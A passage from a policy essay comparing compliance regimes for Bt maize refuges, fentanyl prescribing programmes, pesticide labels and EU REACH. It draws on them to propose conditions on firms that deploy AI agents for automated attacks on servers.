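| Visited farms that met all the refuge rules | 91% | 95% | 94% | 96% | 91% | 86% |

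Critics disputed even the high early figures. The survey reported compliance with the size and distance rules separately, although a farmer had to satisfy both. In an industry survey of the 2000 season, 87% of farmers met the size rule and 82% met the distance rule, but only 71% met both. *Bt Corn Farmer Compliance with Insect Resistance Management Requirements* used a more comprehensive measure in Minnesota and Wisconsin in 2002 and found compliance of 60% to 75%, compared with 80% to 90% in earlier studies. EPA's scientific advisers had also warned that farmers might lie to interviewers.

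The farm visits had a different weakness. In *Complacency on the Farm*, a report for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, Jaffe (2009) expected the visitors to give farmers the benefit of the doubt because they represented companies that wanted to keep the farmers as customers.

The fall after 2006 is also uncertain, because the survey moved from the telephone to the internet in 2007. The companies thought the change added no significant bias but couldn't rule out some effect. But compliance on the visited farms fell by about ten percentage points over the same two years, so the new method can't explain the whole fall. Ignorance of the rules can't explain it all either, because the share of farmers who knew about them rose from 88% in 2002 to 98% in 2008. This led EPA to suspect a degree of "willful non-compliance".

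Falling compliance mattered more because farmers were also planting more Bt maize. Jaffe estimated that the area planted in violation of the rules grew from 2.3 million acres in 2005 to 13.2 million in 2008, almost 15% of the country's maize.

### Why the penalties did not deter

Very few non-compliant farmers lost access to Bt maize seed. EPA counted 674 repeat visits up to 2008 to non-compliant growers of maize that resists corn borers, after which two growers lost access to the seed. Jaffe looked at all types of Bt maize and found 541 serious violations from 2003 to 2007, but only three revocations of access.

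EPA thought repeat visits worked, because nearly everyone who received a warning complied the next year. Jaffe thought the penalty was too weak to deter the others. Both could be right, because a farmer could skip the refuge until a visitor noticed, then plant one the following year and keep buying the seed. The threat of a ban therefore put strong pressure only on the few farmers who had already been warned. A banned farmer could also try another seed company, since the ban covered only one company's products.

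EPA could have put pressure on the companies themselves. All the registrations were due to expire in September 2010, and Jaffe urged EPA not to renew them until compliance improved. He also wanted it to fine companies or restrict their sales if too many customers broke the rules. EPA extended 18 registrations and tightened the conditions. Independent assessors would now make the first visits, and companies would use sales records to identify farmers who had bought Bt seed but little ordinary seed. A farmer who committed a second serious breach within five years would lose access, even if the breaches were not in consecutive years. The seed companies could see that EPA had good reason not to withdraw a product that reduced insecticide use and that farmers planted on tens of millions of acres.

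Compliance did not clearly recover under the new conditions. The inspector general calculated that it averaged 75% from 2011 to 2014 and described it as improving, but the data came from the companies' own reports, which EPA did not verify.

### Putting the refuge in the bag

EPA and the industry credited the improvement to a change in the product. Companies had begun to sell bags of Bt seed premixed with ordinary seed, so a farmer who planted the bag also planted the refuge. According to industry figures in Davis's *Report Shows Increase in Corn Refuge Compliance*, the share of growers who planted only mixed bags rose from 18% in 2013 to 47% in 2014. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* says that such bags assure compliance.

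The mixed bag isn't enough in the South, where cotton plants often contain the same toxins as the corn, or similar ones, so several generations of insects encounter them in a single year. Texas A&M's *Refuge Requirements for Texas Bt Corn Targeted at Caterpillar Pests* (2025) explains that southern farmers may plant mixed bags but must still plant a separate refuge.

In 2020 EPA proposed stricter checks on those refuges. Seed companies would have had to make visits and report them to EPA, according to Hamby and Dively. Farmers and dealers who broke the rules would have lost access faster, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *How to Save Bt* (2020). The National Corn Growers Association opposed the compulsory measures and asked for a bag with 20% ordinary seed instead (NCGA, 2020). Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits* reports that the National Cotton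 Council questioned whether EPA had the legal authority to penalise farmers at all. A revised version kept closer monitoring in the cotton states, but EPA was still negotiating it with the seed industry when K-State Agronomy eUpdate's *EPA proposes changes to address Bt resistance in corn ear pests* appeared. Under EPA's current guidance, farmers who break the rules still get a warning first and may lose access after two consecutive years of violations.

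### Who reports bad news?

The seed companies also had to tell EPA if insects were becoming resistant. In 2009 researchers in Iowa found corn rootworms, a beetle pest, that had become resistant to Bt maize. The companies did not report the case and denied the researchers' findings, according to the inspector general. The company concerned also resisted making a plan to contain the insects. By the time it accepted that they were resistant, the growing season was over.

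Farmers and researchers had no direct way to report such problems to EPA. The inspector general recommended that EPA create one and publish the compliance reports, and EPA agreed to both. EPA has released summaries of some reports, but people must still file a freedom-of-information request to get the full reports. The list from EPA (2024) ends with the report for 2021.

The Iowa research suggested that planting too few refuges may have contributed to the resistance. The European Food Safety Authority's *Assessment of the 2021 post-market environmental monitoring report* reached a similar view about several cases of resistance elsewhere. It also reports much higher compliance in Europe, 97.6% in Spain and apparently 100% in Portugal. The Spanish figure isn't directly comparable with the American ones, because it comes from a survey of farmers and counts farms too small to need a refuge as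 compliant. EPA still considers refuges largely successful at delaying resistance, even though many farmers didn't plant them properly.

### Drugs: checking the people but not the patient

Since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to make a drug's manufacturer run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, when the drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Some REMS programmes only provide information. Under the strictest kind, patients can get the drug only if the prescriber and the pharmacy have enrolled and accepted certain duties. The FDA can fine the manufacturer for breaking the programme's requirements. It leaves the general supervision of doctors and pharmacists to the states, so the immediate sanction for a doctor or pharmacist is exclusion from the programme.

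One programme covered fast-acting fentanyl products that patients absorb through the mouth or nose. The FDA had approved them for sudden cancer pain in people already used to strong opioids. In anyone else, the same dose could stop the patient's breathing. From 2012 the manufacturers ran a shared programme for patients treated outside hospital:

1. The doctor studied the training material, passed a test and enrolled.
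2. The doctor and the patient signed an agreement about the risks.
3. The pharmacy trained its staff and enrolled.
4. Before each sale, a computer system checked that the doctor and the pharmacy had enrolled.
5. Wholesalers supplied only enrolled pharmacies.

The system could check whether people had enrolled, but it relied on the doctor to decide whether the patient was used to opioids. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman and colleagues, 2019) examined the programme's reports to the FDA. Insurance claims analysed in those reports suggested that between a third and just over half of the patients were not used to opioids. Claims data can miss some earlier opioid use, but even a third would be a poor result for a programme whose main purpose was to keep such patients away from the drug.

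In 2020 the FDA required doctors to document the patient's opioid tolerance with each outpatient prescription, and pharmacies to verify it before dispensing. The computer check had existed for eight years by then, but it had been checking something other than tolerance.

The manufacturers also had a reason to want more prescriptions. One of them, Insys, was supposed to help keep its fentanyl spray away from unsuitable patients, but it bribed doctors to prescribe more of it. A jury convicted the company's founder and four other former executives in 2019.

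Official findings on REMS programmes in general are also discouraging. In 2013 the health department's inspector general reviewed 49 programmes, including some that did little more than provide information, and reported that the FDA considered only seven to have met all their goals. The FDA often lacked the data to tell whether the other 42 had failed, and nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments left out information it had requested.

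Strict access controls can also do harm. In 2025 the FDA ended its restricted-access programme for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can dangerously lower white blood cell counts. The agency concluded that the programme was no longer necessary and expected that ending it would improve patients' access.

### Pesticides: a label with the force of law

EPA must normally register a pesticide before a company can sell it in the United States. EPA also approves the label, which may specify the crops, the dose and the protective clothing. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, no person may use a registered pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". This duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it also binds a farmer who gets a half-empty drum from a neighbour.

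States do most of the enforcement. Their inspectors examine spraying records, investigate complaints and take samples from damaged crops. Under the Act, farmers who spray their own land normally get a warning first, and the basic maximum fine for a later offence is $1,000, before adjustments for inflation. Commercial sprayers face higher fines. The pesticide's maker doesn't have to inspect either group.

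The weedkiller dicamba shows the limits of this approach. After EPA approved its use on soybeans engineered to survive it, dicamba drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged other crops. EPA added label restrictions, such as limits on the wind speed and time of day for spraying. In 2020 a federal appeals court cancelled the registrations, partly because EPA had not properly considered evidence that many users were breaking the rules. The court thought the label was difficult, if not impossible, to follow.

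EPA then approved new labels with further restrictions, but received about 3,500 reports of alleged dicamba damage from the 2021 season. These reports don't measure how many users broke the law, because dicamba can evaporate and move after someone has sprayed it correctly.

The same Act covers Bt maize, because it treats the toxin in the plant as a pesticide. EPA made seed companies print the refuge size on the bag or its tag. But it still relied on contracts with farmers, and it says any requirements under its newer rootworm rules apply to the companies themselves. An instruction on a package isn't automatically a duty that the regulator can enforce against the buyer.

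### Chemicals: follow the conditions or justify your own

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, also binds users directly but gives them more choice. A company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a substance a year generally has to assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company writes "exposure scenarios" that describe how customers can use it safely, and attaches them to the safety data sheet that suppliers pass down the supply chain. The scenarios specify, for example, how long a worker may handle the substance and what ventilation the room needs.

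Suppose a scenario allows a workshop to clean metal with a solvent for four hours a day, but the workshop wants to do it for eight. The workshop can ask the supplier to assess the longer period, change its own process or find a supplier whose scenario covers it. Otherwise it has to write its own chemical safety report and notify the European Chemicals Agency, with some exceptions, such as for small quantities. If the workshop discovers that the supplier's precautions don't work, it has to tell the supplier, which might not have learned this from its own tests.

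REACH goes further for some of the most dangerous substances, which nobody may use after a set date without authorisation. A user can rely on its supplier's authorisation only if it follows the conditions and notifies the agency. This is the closest of the four regimes to an approval condition that binds a deployer by law. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would hold the approval, and the security firm would have to register its use of the model and obey the approval's conditions.

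National authorities inspect the users and can punish them. The supplier has to provide the information but doesn't have to police its customers. The quality of that information is a weak point. A Europe-wide inspection project reported in 2024 that about a third of the safety data sheets it checked broke the rules. Even a careful user can't follow a condition that the supplier left out, but the figure doesn't measure how many users ignored a correct sheet.

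Under the EU AI Act, a developer's use policy binds its customers only by contract. A rule modelled on REACH would require customers to follow approved conditions or justify different ones to a regulator. The security firm could then run automatic attacks without human approval only if it showed that another precaution was good enough.

### What would work for AI models?

None of these schemes was an experiment, and their figures measure different things, so comparing them can't show which design would work best for AI. But each has weaknesses a regulator could avoid copying.

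A developer that hosts its model has more control than any of the suppliers in these schemes. It can refuse the security firm's next request, while a seed company can refuse to sell to a farmer next spring but can't recall seed already planted. The developer could also check each job, as pharmacies checked each fentanyl prescription, by requiring proof that the client owns the server before the agent attacks it.

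The fentanyl programme suggests that the proof should be more than another signature. For a public website, the developer could ask the owner to place a code on the site and then check for it. That would be much harder to fake than a permission letter. This check wouldn't work for a machine the developer can't reach. If the firm bought the model through a reseller, the reseller might have to do the checking.

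The mixed seed bag suggests building the precaution into the product where possible. If the developer also runs the agent's tools, it could require a second person to log in and approve the attack before the attack tool runs. To break the rule, the firm would then have to work around the precaution rather than just neglect it. But if the firm runs the tools on its own machines, as many deployers do, the developer can't add this requirement to them.

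Penalties should start with the first serious breach. A warning makes sense for a firm that has kept incomplete records, but a firm that knowingly attacks a server without permission should lose access immediately. A firm banned by one developer may still be able to use another's model, just as a farmer banned by one seed company may be able to buy from another. Seed companies agreed on common procedures for dealing with offenders and reported jointly to the EPA, but competition law might make similar coordination risky for AI developers.

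The regulator also needs information that doesn't pass through the developer. The Iowa case shows the risk of relying on a company to report trouble caused by its own product or customers. The security firm's clients and employees, and the owners of damaged servers, should be able to contact the regulator directly. Someone independent should also choose and inspect a sample of deployers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

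A frontier model has more varied uses than maize seed, which has one main use, or a pesticide, whose label can list the permitted crops. The same model can summarise a contract or attack a server. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single set of rules could suit all the companies that modify models. A label covering every possible use would be even longer than dicamba's, which is another reason to write conditions only for a few dangerous uses. REACH's option of justifying a different precaution would help with uses that nobody foresaw, if the regulator had enough experts to read the justifications.

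AI models also change much faster than the products these schemes cover. EPA usually registered Bt maize products for between five and twelve years, and REACH generally gives users a year to comply after they receive a new exposure scenario. Fable 5 had two successors within six months of its release. If a deployer had a year to adapt to each model's conditions, it might replace the model before they took effect. The conditions would therefore have to apply to the deployer's activity and carry over from one model to the next.

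Breaches are also harder to measure with AI agents than with refuges. An inspector can measure a refuge, and sales records show whether the farmer bought any ordinary seed. Even so, estimates of compliance in the early 2000s ranged from 60% to more than 90%. An AI agent's attack looks much the same with or without permission, so a regulator that relied on developers to report compliance rates would probably get figures even less reliable than the seed companies'.

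Refuges can work even when many farmers cheat. Resistance develops across a whole population of insects, so one missing refuge makes little difference if the neighbours have planted theirs, and 75% compliance may delay resistance for years. But if a security firm lets its AI agent break into a hospital, the care taken by other firms doesn't protect the patients. A compliance rate that was tolerable for maize could therefore be far too low for the most dangerous uses of AI.
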